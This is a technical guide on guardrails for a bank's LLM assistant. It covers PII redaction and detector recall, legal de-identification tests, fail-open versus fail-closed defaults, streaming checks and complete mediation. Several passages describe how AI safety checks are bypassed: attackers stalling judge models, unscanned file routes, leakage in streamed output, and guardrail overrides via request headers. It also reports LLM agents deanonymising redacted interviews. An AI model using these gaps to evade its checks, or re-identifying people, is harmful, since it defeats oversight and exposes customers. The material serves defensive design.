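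An LLM can redact a message by listing the sensitive strings, which ordinary code then finds in the text. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a test of five detectors, located the LLMs' findings this way because the character positions LLMs give are not always reliable. The lookup fails if the model changes a string, for example by adding spaces and returning "4021 775 632". The LLM also has to read the original message, so this method hides nothing from an outside provider unless the bank runs the detecting model itself.

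### How much the detectors find

Published figures for the same tool differ greatly. Yashwant and colleagues tested four designs on 100 synthetic résumés containing 900 pieces of personal data. The design that used patterns plus the known name found 88.9% of the data, and the three designs with an entity recogniser, including Presidio, found all of it. But the résumés all had the same layout and drew their names from short lists, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence of how well a design would work on real customers' messages.

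Jathanna tested Presidio and SurrogateShield on 1,124 synthetic queries. Presidio found 94.4% of people's names but only 61.4% of phone numbers. SurrogateShield found about 99% of both, though Jathanna had tuned its thresholds on the same queries.

Vats and colleagues used much harder records, with 51 types of personal data in 25 languages. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive types, such as health, religion and date of birth, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. For partial mentions, such as the last four digits of an identity number, Presidio found only 2% and Claude found 84%. These records were also synthetic, and Vats and colleagues caution that generated text may state sensitive facts more clearly than people do.

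| Test | Share that Presidio found | Share that another method found |
|---|---|---|
| Yashwant and colleagues, résumés | 100%, with added patterns | 88.9%, patterns and known name |
| Jathanna, queries, 11 types of data | 92.9% | 99.2%, SurrogateShield |
| Vats and colleagues, most sensitive types | 7% | 77%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

A detector can also redact too much. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), a version of Presidio found 74.7% of the personal data in tutoring chats, but only about a quarter of what it flagged was personal data. LLMs that received the mathematical context found about as much personal data and made up to 90% fewer false detections. A bank's messages also contain many harmless numbers, such as fees, dates and balances, so the bank should test its detector on its own conversations before relying on these results.

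### From items to whole documents

All these figures measure recall per item, the share of sensitive items that the detector finds. A customer cares whether the guardrail found every item in the document. If each item has the same chance *r* of being found, and errors are independent, then the chance of fully cleaning a document with *n* items is

```
chance of a fully clean document = r^n

0.98^20 = 0.67
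```

A detector that finds 98% of items misses at least one in about a third of documents that contain 20. Twenty is not unusually many, since the records of Vats and colleagues averaged 24.

| Recall per item | 4 items, as in Nora's message | 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 36% |
| 98% | 92% | 67% |
| 99% | 96% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% |

To fully clean 99% of the 20-item documents, the detector would have to find 99.95% of items, or miss only one in 2,000.

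Real errors are rarely independent, so the bank should count clean documents directly instead of calculating the number from item recall. At 98% recall, a 20-item document has 0.4 misses on average. If all the misses fall in a few documents, as many as 98% of documents can be clean. If no document has more than one miss, only 60% are. In the résumé test, each résumé had nine items, and patterns alone had a recall of 0.889. If the misses had been independent, about 35% of the résumés would have been clean (0.889 to the ninth power). None were, because every résumé named one reference and the patterns missed all 100 of those names.

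One easy improvement is to search the rest of the conversation for each value the detector finds. If the detector recognises "June" in one sentence but not in the next, this search catches the second mention.

### Replacing what the detector found

The bank can replace the four items in Nora's message in several ways.

| Replacement | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | I'm , Dayton. Why did account pay a $10 fee when my sister pays nothing? |
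| Type labels | I'm {NAME}, {ADDRESS}, Dayton. Why did account {ACCOUNT} pay a $10 fee when my sister {NAME} pays nothing? |
| Realistic substitutes | I'm Maria Stone, 82 Hill Road, Dayton. Why did account 5930118244 pay a $10 fee when my sister Claire pays nothing? |
| Numbered tokens | I'm [PERSON_1], [ADDRESS_1], Dayton. Why did account [ACCOUNT_1] pay a $10 fee when my sister [PERSON_2] pays nothing? |

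Deletion reveals the least but can make a sentence unreadable. Type labels show what kind of information is missing, but Nora and June get the same label. Substitutes and numbered tokens distinguish the two women, provided the guardrail uses the same replacement each time a value appears. But Yashwant and colleagues' code gives a full name one token and the first name alone another, so if Nora later signed off as "Nora", she would appear in the redacted text as a third person.

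If the application stores which token stands for which value, it can restore the originals after the model replies. The model writes "[PERSON_1], your account pays the fee because...", and Nora sees her own name in place of the token. WSO2's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail*, the documentation for a gateway add-on, describes two modes. In one, the gateway inserts placeholders such as EMAIL_0001 and restores the original values in the response. In the other, it replaces the values with five asterisks, and the originals can't be restored.

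Substitutes can be reversible too, but they are harder to restore because the model may shorten "Maria Stone" to "Maria". SurrogateShield first looks for the whole substitute, then for its separate words if it didn't find the whole name, and then for approximate matches. Without that condition, a substitute called Ashley could lead it to change "Ashley County" in the same answer.

Substitute account numbers are risky when the model can call tools. The model would request a lookup of account 5930118244, which passes the checksum and might belong to another customer. If the application fails to restore Nora's number before running the lookup, it could return that customer's data. With a token such as [ACCOUNT_1], the same mistake would only make the lookup fail, because the token doesn't match any account.

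### The cost to answer quality

Jathanna scored how similar each redacted query was in meaning to the original. Queries with substitutes scored 94.85%, and queries with type labels scored 81.59%. The score favours substitutes almost automatically, because a name resembles another name more closely than a label does. Jathanna did not test whether substitutes led to better answers from the model, so the 13-point gap is weak evidence for a bank choosing between the two.

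Redaction probably has little effect on the answers to most of the bank's questions. The assistant can explain a $10 fee without Nora's name, street or account number, as long as the lookup still works. Redaction causes problems when the answer depends on a redacted detail. If students under 25 pay no fee, the model can't apply that rule to "{AGE}", and a substitute age is worse because the model could confidently give the wrong answer. The bank can avoid both problems by having code check its records and pass only the result, "eligible for the student account", to the model.

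Substitutes for places have a similar problem. When a user asks for something nearby, SurrogateShield keeps the street and changes the house number by two to eight. The model can then still recommend a local pharmacy, but the substitute address reveals almost exactly where the user is.

Excessive redaction also harms answers. Bedrock recognises a payment card even from its last four digits, according to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*. If the bank masks that category, "your card ending in 4471" may lose the digits a customer with two cards needs to tell them apart.

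Delay is a minor problem by comparison. The fastest design with a recogniser in Yashwant and colleagues' test took a median of 13 milliseconds, while a typical LLM call took about nine seconds.

### Where copies remain

Bedrock's filter can mask Nora's details in her message, but the model can still receive them through a tool result. According to AWS, the filter does not check for personal data in tool definitions, in the arguments the model writes into a tool call, or in the results the application returns to the model. If the bank's `lookup_account` tool returned Nora's name, address and full account number, Bedrock would not mask any of them.

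The bank can fix this more reliably in the lookup function than with a detector. The function can omit the address and return an internal reference, such as the "A-2207" in the earlier refund call, instead of the account number.

Redaction can also leave personal data in logs. If the bank turns on Bedrock's model invocation logs, their input field always contains the original request, even when the guardrail has masked it for the model. AWS also warns that blocked content appears in these logs as plain text. If a rule blocked any message with a card number, the number would not reach the model but would still be stored in the log. Bedrock's trace, the report on what the guardrail detected, also returns each original value in a field named `match`. AWS includes the value so that the application can use it, but a developer who saves the trace also saves the personal data. To mask its logs,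 the bank would have to set up a separate AWS feature.

Nora's message can leave copies in many other places.

| Place | How the original gets there | What the bank can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history on Nora's screen | She needs to see her real details | Limit staff access and set a deletion date |
| History that the application resends with each turn | The application redacts only the newest message | Keep a second, redacted history for the model |
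| Detection service | A remote detector has to read the original | Run the detector on the bank's own servers |
| Model provider | The detector misses an item, or a tool result contains it | Redact tool results as well |
| Application logs and monitoring traces | Developers record prompts and responses for debugging | Redact before the logging code runs |
| Logs of the bank's tools | The application restores the number before the lookup | Use an internal reference |
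| Search index | The bank indexes old conversations | Redact before indexing |
| Training and test data | A team reuses old logs | Check the data again before reuse |
| Table of tokens | It lists every original value beside its token | Encrypt it and delete it early |

The second row is easy to overlook. If Nora gives her account number in her first message and then asks five more questions, an application that redacts only the newest message sends the number to the provider with each of those questions, as part of the unredacted history. SurrogateShield avoids this by storing one history with real values for the user and another with substitutes for the model. It encrypts its table of substitutes separately for each conversation.

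Redaction can come too late when the application streams its answer, as can Bedrock's relevance check. In Umbraco's product, a redaction rule on a streamed response only logs a warning, because the software cannot take back text it has already sent. A bank that wants to redact answers should hold back the text until the check finishes, at least for answers that draw on account data.

A revised rule could cover most of these places:

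```yaml
# INVENTED EXAMPLE
personal_data:
  find: customer's recorded details, patterns with checksums, entity recogniser
  user_input: replace with numbered tokens
  tool_result: drop fields the answer does not need, then replace
  tool_call: restore the original values
  final_output: restore names, show only the last 4 digits of account numbers
  logs_and_traces: write tokens only
  token_table: encrypted, one per conversation
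```

### Identifying people from what is left

Even if a detector finds every name and identifying number, the remaining context can reveal who someone is. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a 37-year-old female nephrologist in Brisbane. Each of these four details fits many people, but very few people fit all of them. A customer of the bank might write, "I sold the only bakery in town to the mayor last month. Why is my business account still open?" An entity recogniser would find nothing to remove, but many people in town could identify the customer.

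LLMs that can search the web have made this kind of identification much easier. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, and in some cases to a single person.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm those identities, so Wen and Li also built 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people. They then tested 12 combinations of models and settings on 143 interviews that at least one combination had already identified. The interviews contained no personal names even before the additional redaction.

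| Additional redaction | Average share of people identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks named entities | 62.0% |
| Presidio masks named entities, then a paraphrase | 45.9% |
| A trained model removes identifying passages | 35.1% |
| False details replace identifying ones | 34.2% |

After Presidio masked the named entities, at least one combination of details still identified the person in 85.3% of the 143 interviews. Masking changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's job and a project. Using false details worked better, but it made the interviews inaccurate, and some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

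These rates do not apply to the average bank customer. The test included only people who had posted about themselves online and whom at least one model could identify. A short question about a fee also reveals far less than a long interview about someone's career. The risk is greatest for long complaints and descriptions of hardship, which are the conversations a bank is most likely to keep and study. For these, the bank should delete whole passages that aren't needed to answer the customer, or keep only a summary such as "complaint about a business-account fee".

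### De-identified and pseudonymised data in law

*Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of de-identification as legal rather than technical, because the law regulates data that identify people. The legal tests differ considerably.

HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, allows two ways to de-identify data. Under "safe harbor", an organisation removes 18 listed kinds of identifier and must not know of a way to identify the person from what remains. Alternatively, an expert determines that the risk of identification is very small. Under the CCPA, California's consumer-privacy law, data counts as de-identified only if it cannot reasonably be linked to a particular consumer. The business must also commit publicly to not re-identifying the data and bind recipients by contract. Neither law is aimed at bank chats, but they illustrate the difference between a checklist and a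 general test.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers pseudonymised data, which someone can link back to a person using separately held information, but not anonymous data. Nora's message with numbered tokens is pseudonymised because the bank has the table.

| Test | Nora's message with tokens |
|---|---|
| HIPAA safe harbor | Fails, because cities are on the list and "Dayton" remains |
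| HIPAA expert route | Depends on the expert's analysis |
| CCPA | Probably fails while the bank holds the token table |
| GDPR | Personal data for the bank; for others, it depends on their role and means of identifying Nora |

European authorities have moved towards the view in the last row. In January 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, said that pseudonymised data remain personal data if someone can link them back to a person, as SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025) reports. In September, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on a dispute over comments from people affected by the collapse of a Spanish bank. An EU agency had sent the comments to a consulting firm without the information that linked each one to its author, according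 to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* reports that the court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person".

Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the tokenised messages are personal data for both the bank and a model provider that processes them on the bank's behalf, even if the provider never sees the table. The GDPR therefore still applies when the bank sends them to such a provider. The provider has to judge the data from the bank's perspective, and the bank can identify Nora.

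If a provider used the messages for its own purposes, such as training a model, the likelihood of identifying someone would be judged from the provider's perspective. It would have to be insignificant but would not have to be zero. The draft counts web searches as a possible means of identification, so results like Wen and Li's are relevant to that judgement. It also gives contracts limited weight, so a provider's promise not to identify anyone would not be enough on its own.

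These rules may still change. The EDPB's consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states also agreed that month on their position for a reform of the GDPR, which would keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. For now, a bank in the EU should treat tokenised messages at its provider as personal data, with the usual contracts and deletion dates. Under the EDPB's draft, organisations should also not call data "de-identified" while the people in them remain identifiable, which would rule out that word for Nora's message.

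## What should happen when a check cannot run?

Suppose the bank's judge model is down when the assistant drafts "You'd do better moving your savings into our index fund." The profile forbids this sentence, but the guardrail must decide whether to send or withhold the answer without the judge model's verdict.

Computer security has a principle for such cases called "fail-safe defaults", one of eight that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975 for protecting information in computers. The principle is to grant access only where a rule permits it. A mistake in such rules tends to shut out someone who should have access, and that person complains. If the rules instead list whom to keep out, a mistake tends to let someone in, possibly without anyone noticing.

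The bank's rule on investment advice blocks an answer only if the judge returns "yes". If the judge returns nothing, the recommendation would by default reach the customer. The profile's line `if_a_check_cannot_run: block` prevents this by blocking any answer whose check was not completed.

The terms "fail open" and "fail closed" are harder to misread than "fail-safe", which does not reliably describe what a product does. In OpenAI's Guardrails library, the default "Fail-Safe Mode" treats a check that cannot run, for example because of an invalid model name, as one that found nothing. Developers have to choose "Fail-Secure Mode" to get an error instead.

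### Six ways to end up without a clear verdict

| Case | Example at the bank | Sensible first response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The judge model hasn't answered after five seconds | Try once more, then use a backup |
| Service error | The grounding service is overloaded | Try once more, then use a backup |
| Unreadable verdict | The judge writes a paragraph instead of rule numbers | Ask once more, then block |
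| Over-long input | A customer pastes in a 60-page letter | Ask for a shorter message |
| Missing configuration | The profile names a judge model that no longer exists | Block and alert the developers |
| Uncertainty | The judge answers "unsure" | Ask a person, or block |

If the judge processes the recommendation and wrongly returns "none", the check has still run, so no failure setting can correct the miss.

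A judge may return a verdict that code cannot read reliably. Suppose the bank's judge, which should reply only with rule numbers or "none", writes, "None, although rule 2 comes close." Code that looks for "none" allows the answer, while code that looks for digits blocks it. A safer parser accepts only the agreed forms and treats anything else as an error. The *Guardrails* documentation for ByteChef, a platform for building automated workflows, describes this approach. ByteChef's judges return a confidence score from 0 to 1, so 0.69 is a verdict but 1.4 is a failed check.

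A check that runs but returns an uncertain result is a borderline case. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model with an "uncertain" label, which an operator can treat as a reason either to keep monitoring or to intervene. The bank could have an employee review a refund labelled uncertain. For an uncertain answer about funds, blocking is simpler because the customer is waiting.

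Input that is too long to scan in full can pass without anyone noticing. Fiddler, which sells guardrails that plug into other companies' gateways, scans up to 50,000 characters per request by default. It starts with the newest messages and skips whatever doesn't fit. Unless the customer changes another default, the skipped text can still go through. ByteChef's pattern checks instead reject any text longer than 1,048,576 characters.

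Some failures last until someone fixes them, while others end on their own. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* describes how LiteLLM, a gateway to many companies' models, connects to a security service from Palo Alto Networks. Customers choose whether to allow requests (fail open) or block them (fail closed) after timeouts, rate limits and server errors, but a rejected access key or an invalid security profile always blocks them. This is a good distinction because a timeout may affect a handful of requests, whereas a wrong key would disable the check on all of them until someone noticed.

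The gateway may also be unable to read the content it should check. *Guardrail Behavior*, the documentation for API7's AISIX gateway, treats this separately from a service that doesn't answer. In record-only mode, a check lets the request through if the service is down, but it can block a malformed request unless the operator has chosen to fail open. A bank that uses record-only mode to test a check without affecting customers could therefore still block some of their requests.

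### What products do by default

Vendors choose different defaults. As of April 2026, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service completes a request without filtering if its filter is down or too slow. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway add-on that rejects a request with HTTP status 503 (service unavailable) if Bedrock doesn't respond within five seconds. Grafana's *Set up guards* gives the same five-second limit, after which the request goes ahead unchecked.

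Google's guardrail for conversational agents can be set to fail open on errors, according to Google Cloud's *Guardrail.Types.LlmPolicy*. Penserai's *LLM Guardrails* covers Acteon, a gateway that uses a language model to review automated actions before they run.

| Product | Default when a check cannot run | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI (Microsoft) | open, with an error in the response | the application can withhold the answer |
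| MuleSoft | closed, status 503 | open |
| Grafana, checks on requests | open | closed |
| ByteChef | closed | none |
| Google Cloud | depends on the `FailOpen` setting | |
| OpenAI Guardrails library | open | raise an error |
| LiteLLM with Prisma AIRS | closed | open, for temporary errors only |
| Fiddler, failures inside its own checks | open | closed |
| AISIX | closed since version 0.11.0 | open |
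| Acteon (Penserai) | closed | open |

AISIX and Acteon both used to fail open. Penserai's reason for the change is that someone who turns on a safety check expects unchecked actions to be blocked. That seems right, but such a change means an upgrade can alter what happens in an outage even though the bank's own file is the same. The bank should therefore write out every failure setting, even where it matches the default.

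Grafana handles stored data differently. Before it saves a conversation, it applies the customer's redaction rules. If it can't load them, it uses the last ones it loaded, and if it has none, it rejects the data with a status that means the sender should try again later. Failing closed does less harm here because a log entry can be saved a few minutes late, while a customer in a chat probably won't wait that long.

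When two products are chained, one can undo the other's settings. If LiteLLM calls Fiddler and one of Fiddler's detectors times out, Fiddler by default still returns a success code (status 200) with an ordinary result. LiteLLM treats the check as completed, so its own fail-closed settings have no effect. To close every gap, the customer has to set two controls in LiteLLM and a third in Fiddler. LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 also accept one of these settings without applying it. The bank therefore can't tell from the configuration file alone how the system fails, and needs to test it by disconnecting the checks.

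### Failing closed on Azure

Azure OpenAI has no line like the bank's `if_a_check_cannot_run: block`, so the application has to enforce the rule. In Microsoft's example of an unfiltered answer, the response has status 200, the generated text and this field:

```
"content_filter_results": {
  "error": {
    "code": "content_filter_error",
    "message": "The contents are not filtered"
  }
}
```

An application that reads only an answer's text would display the answer as usual. Microsoft advises developers to look for the error, and the simplest way to fail closed is to withhold any answer that has one.

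That test is an exclusion too. If Microsoft renamed the field, the application would find no error and send everything. The application can't simply require the field to be present either, because Microsoft's basic example of an answer that passed has no filter details at all. But Azure can also return annotations, which give a result for each harm category. With annotations on, the application can demand a clean result for every category:

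```python
# SIMPLIFIED EXAMPLE for a complete, non-streamed answer
CATEGORIES = ["hate", "sexual", "violence", "self_harm"]

def may_send(choice):
    results = choice.get("content_filter_results") or {}
    if "error" in results or choice["finish_reason"] == "content_filter":
        return False
    return all(results.get(c, {}).get("filtered") is False
               for c in CATEGORIES)
```

If a result is missing, the function returns `False` and the customer gets the bank's fixed message. A developer who forgot to turn on annotations would find out at once, because the assistant would never answer.

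### Streaming and late verdicts

Chat applications usually stream an answer, showing it while the model is still writing. A check that finishes after the customer has read the recommendation can end the conversation, but it is too late to block the recommendation. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) explains that when a check needs the complete answer, either the user waits or harmful text appears before the system withdraws it.

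Suppose the model writes 50 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, the answer has 300 tokens, and each check takes half a second.

| Method | First text appears after | Checks | What the customer may see before a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer the whole answer | 6.5 seconds | 1 | nothing |
| Check segments of 50 tokens | 1.5 seconds | 6 | the earlier segments |
| Check afterwards | almost no delay | 1 | the whole answer |

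Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* makes the segment size configurable. Smaller segments allow earlier rejection but require more calls to the guardrail.

Azure and Bedrock check each segment of text before releasing it by default, but both offer a faster asynchronous mode that releases the text first. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, Azure's asynchronous filter guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation. The index-fund recommendation is only 56 characters long, so the customer could read all of it before the signal came. The bank's assistant is a customer-facing chatbot in a regulated industry, and Microsoft recommends the default mode for these. Bedrock's asynchronous mode blocks only the text that follows a detection and cannot mask personal data, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

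A violation can also span two segments. ByteChef's pattern checks examine each segment of a stream separately, so they would miss account number 4021775632 if it arrived as "40217" and "75632". Umbraco's *Guardrails* page describes a partial fix, in which the software always holds back the last 100 characters and checks them again with each new segment. Part of a longer match can still leak. The page's account conflicts with the logged warning that Umbraco describes elsewhere, so a customer would have to test which behaviour it gets.

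It is harder to check part of a response for a forbidden meaning than for a forbidden number. The forbidden comparison from the earlier example begins, "Our savings account paid 2% last year and our equity fund returned 11%", which might pass on its own. The violation becomes clear with the next sentence, "Most customers your age have switched", but by then the customer has read the first.

A check that sees only the first sentence of an answer could also make the opposite error and block a proper refusal. For example, an answer might begin, "Some websites will tell you to move your savings into an index fund", and continue, "We can't advise you on that." According to *FreoStream* (2026), this lack of later context causes both false blocks on sensitive but harmless text and weaker resistance to attacks.

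After each sentence, SentGuard checks the answer so far while the model writes the next sentence. The customer sees only sentences that have passed. Across five benchmarks, it caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. At the bank's 10,000 answers a day, that rate would mean roughly 740 false blocks a day.

Ordinary guard models can do much worse on unfinished text. On complete answers, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen was almost as accurate as SentGuard, with average scores of 88.5 and 88.7 on a measure that combines misses and false detections. But when Yu and colleagues applied Qwen3Guard sentence by sentence to their own benchmark, it flagged 45.39% of the safe answers. The benchmark favours SentGuard, which they trained on similar data. Even so, a bank shouldn't assume that a guard model it tested on whole answers will work on fragments.

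A fail-closed default may not cover streamed output. MuleSoft's add-on passes streamed answers through unchecked. ByteChef has no fail-open mode, yet most of its judge-model checks don't run on streamed output. With LiteLLM and Fiddler's default settings, the first text reaches the user in about a second, and an error appears only after the complete answer. Fiddler advises customers who need reliable enforcement to turn streaming off.

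The bank should do the same. Its answers are mostly a few sentences long, so buffering a whole answer adds little delay, and the citation rule needs complete statements anyway. Buffering also avoids showing a half-finished answer when a check fails midway. For example, if the customer sees "Transfers are free" but the guardrail stops the next sentence, "The exception is international transfers, which cost 1%", the answer is wrong.

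### The cost of failing closed

Every outage of a fail-closed check stops permitted requests. If a request needs four checks, each available 99.9% of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance that all four are working is

```
0.999^4 = 0.996006
```

The guardrail therefore stops 3,994 of every 1,000,000 requests, or about 4,000.

| Availability of each check | 1 check | 4 checks | 8 checks |
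|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 39,404 | 77,255 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 3,994 | 7,972 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 400 | 800 |

For comparison, the single check in the earlier example had a false-block rate of 1% and wrongly stopped 9,990 of 1,000,000 messages while working normally. A bank worried about turning customers away will often gain more from a more accurate classifier than from one with less downtime.

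Real outages aren't spread evenly. An availability of 99.9% allows almost nine hours of downtime a year, and if those hours come together, the assistant is useless for a whole working day. The checks are also unlikely to fail independently. If all four depend on the same cloud provider and fail only when it does, they stop about 1,000 requests instead of 3,994, but no check can back up another.

Availability also depends on the timeout. If one verdict in 200 takes longer than a second, a one-second timeout limits the check's availability to 99.5%, even if the service never goes down. A longer timeout makes customers wait. Four checks run in sequence, each with a five-second limit, can take 20 seconds to produce a refusal.

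On these averages, failing open looks attractive. If 0.1% of messages are forbidden, as in the earlier example, and the check is down 0.1% of the time, failing open lets 1,000 of every 1,000,000 messages through unchecked, and about one of them is forbidden. Failing closed would block that message, but also about 999 permitted ones.

But this assumes that outages are unrelated to who is sending the messages. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that attackers can keep a judge model from reaching a verdict. An attacker can then bypass the check if the system fails open, or cause an outage if it fails closed.

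This is a good reason for the bank not to use judge models for decisions that code can make. The refund cap compares numbers from the ledger, so it still works when a judge model is stuck. The investment advice rule needs a judge, so if the judge is down for an hour, it is probably better to take the assistant offline for that hour than to run it without the rule.

The bank also has to notice when checks are failing. Penserai recommends alerts on the number of errors before alerts on the share of actions blocked. Suppose a fail-open check normally blocks 100 of 10,000 messages, and half of its calls start to fail. It now blocks about 50, so a chart of blocked messages makes it look as if fewer messages needed blocking.

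Some gateways label traffic they let through unscanned. LiteLLM adds "unscanned" to the guardrail's name in the response, and AISIX records the cause of each bypass, with some exceptions. For example, if a stream exceeds AISIX's buffer and the operator has chosen to release it, the text goes out unscanned and AISIX records no bypass.

### When blocking does harm

Refusal isn't always the safe outcome. In *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle*, Massacci argues that Saltzer and Schroeder tacitly assumed a system meant to provide information, where a refused user is no worse off than before. That assumption doesn't hold when software controls physical things. One of Massacci's examples is a 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed after software acting on faulty sensor readings overrode the pilots.

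A bank's chat is much closer to the systems of 1975, but it has similar cases. Suppose a customer writes at two in the morning that someone has stolen her card. If a check on her message can't run, the bank's fixed reply offers help by phone, possibly on a line that opens at nine. If the assistant has a `freeze_card` tool, the bank should let it run when a content check is down, provided that code can still confirm the customer's login and that the card is hers. A mistaken freeze is a nuisance that the bank can reverse, while each hour of delay may let a thief spend more.

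A message about self-harm is another case where silence could do damage. The bank doesn't need to fail open here, because it can show a crisis line's number in fixed text that no model wrote. It can show the fraud hotline's number the same way.

Penserai describes a more ordinary case for failing open, in which the check is advisory and the internal process it covers must not stop when an outside model is down. It recommends adding a comment to the configuration so that a later operator can tell the choice was deliberate.

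### Reduced service at the bank

The single line in the bank's profile treats a stolen card and an index fund alike. A better version sets a response for each rule:

```yaml
# INVENTED EXAMPLE
streaming: off
check_timeout: 2 seconds, one retry
if_a_check_cannot_run:
  investment_advice: use the backup check; if that fails, block
  fee_citation: show the passage from the terms without an answer
  refund_cap: queue for staff
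  account_numbers: block
  card_freeze: allow if code confirms the login and the card's owner
  anything_else: block
log: the rule, the cause and what the guardrail did instead
```

The backup check for investment advice could be a small guard model on the bank's own servers. A second judge from the same provider would help little, because one outage could disable both. If the main judge is down for 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests, and the backup fails independently and is available 99% of the time, only about 10 requests go unchecked.

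The backup should be strict, even if it wrongly blocks many answers. If it blocks 30% of permitted answers, about 300 of those 1,000 customers get a refusal, instead of all of them if the bank had no backup. A 30% rate would be unacceptable in the main check, but the backup handles only one request in a thousand. A backup with many misses would be a poor choice, particularly if an attacker could trigger it.

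When a check on actions cannot run, the assistant can fall back to read-only service. If the ledger is unavailable, for example, it can't check the refund cap, but it can still explain the monthly fee from the published terms. It can also look up accounts if code can confirm who owns them. Otherwise, a lookup could show one customer's balance to another.

Refund requests can wait in a queue, but this only postpones the work. At 200 requests an hour, a three-hour outage leaves 600, which would take one employee 20 hours to review at two minutes each. Once the ledger is back, the application should run the normal check on every queued request and pass only those above the cap to staff. It also has to record the day of each request, or a refund requested on Monday could count against Tuesday's allowance.

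The wording of the refusal matters most when a check fails after the assistant has acted. Suppose the assistant refunds $10, and the check on its final answer then times out. The guardrail withholds the answer and sends the fixed message, "I can't do that here." The customer concludes that the refund failed and asks for it again. For any request that has changed something, the application should write the message from the ledger, such as "We refunded $10 to your account today."

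## Which traffic does a profile cover, and which rule wins?

Version 12 of the bank's profile masks account numbers in the chat's final output. If a separate program emails each customer a summary of the chat without being connected to the guardrail, the email can contain the full number. A rule can also stop working if another setting overrides it or an update resets it.

### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

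*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists "complete mediation" alongside fail-safe defaults in its design principles. Complete mediation means that a system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Recovery is a risk for the bank because refund requests pile up in a queue while the ledger is down. If an engineer clears the queue with a script that calls `refund_fee` directly, all of those refunds bypass the cap check.

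Saltzer and Schroeder are also skeptical of reusing the result of an earlier permission check. Suppose the application confirms at login that Nora co-owns an account and reuses that answer for the rest of the session. If the bank removes her from the account an hour later, she can still look up its balance until she logs out.

The component that enforces complete mediation is called a reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set three requirements for it. A current US government security control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, has the same three.

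| Requirement | Meaning at the bank | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Every refund passes the cap | A new service calls the refund function directly |
| Tamper-proof | Neither the customer nor the model can change the rules | The application lets the customer's request choose the guardrail |
| Small enough to verify | Engineers can analyse and test all the code that enforces the rule | The check is a judge model with billions of parameters |

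The tampering example is possible in Microsoft Foundry, where an application can name a guardrail in a request's header to override the model's guardrail for that call. This is useful if the bank serves staff and customers from the same model. But whoever controls the header can pick the weakest guardrail available, so the bank's server should set the header and discard any value from the customer's app.

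Only some of the bank's rules can meet the size requirement. The refund cap can, because it takes a few lines of code, but nobody can test a judge model on every possible answer about funds.

Anderson used the requirements to show what was wrong with a Honeywell system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended most of this checking while the operating system worked for the user. That made the operating system part of the security mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify. The bank has the same problem if its application runs unchecked functions at the model's request, because the bank must then verify the application too.

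### Traffic that skips the checks

API7's AISIX gateway runs no guardrail on the routes that applications use to upload and download files, according to *Guardrail Behavior*. If Nora attaches a letter and the bank's application sends it through one of these routes, the letter leaves the gateway unchanged. A fail-closed setting makes no difference, because no check runs that could fail. The usage log doesn't mark the missing check. API7 advises customers to screen files before they reach the gateway.

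In AISIX, changing the models can also leave requests unguarded, even if nobody changes the guardrail. If the bank attaches its guardrail to one model and later adds that model to a group that distributes requests among several, requests to the group skip the guardrail, even when they reach that same model. A guardrail on `openai/*` covers every model under that name, but if someone adds a separate entry for `openai/gpt-4o`, that model uses only the new entry's guardrails. Attaching the guardrail to the whole environment avoids both problems.

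Google Cloud skips its language-model policy check for short utterances unless the developer turns on a setting called `allow_short_utterance`. This presumably saves time on messages such as "thanks", but it can also let a prohibited answer through. If a bank's customer asks, "Should I move my savings into your index fund?", the answer "Yes" is investment advice. If the developer doesn't specify the check's scope, it covers only the customer's input, so the bank's rule on investment advice would not run on any answer, whatever its length.

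Even when a judge runs, it may not receive enough text to decide. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* explains that its judge model gets only the latest user message or the assistant's response, without earlier turns or tool calls. That judge would get the "Yes" without the question. Google's check uses the last ten messages by default, which suits this rule better.

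In Bedrock, developers mark which text is the source and which is the question for the grounding check. The other filters skip text marked this way unless the developer adds a second mark.

| Mark on the text | Role in the grounding check | Other filters |
|---|---|---|
| `grounding_source` | source | skip it |
| `query` | question | skip it |
| `guard_content`, or no mark | answer to check | check it |
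| `grounding_source` and `guard_content` | source | check it |
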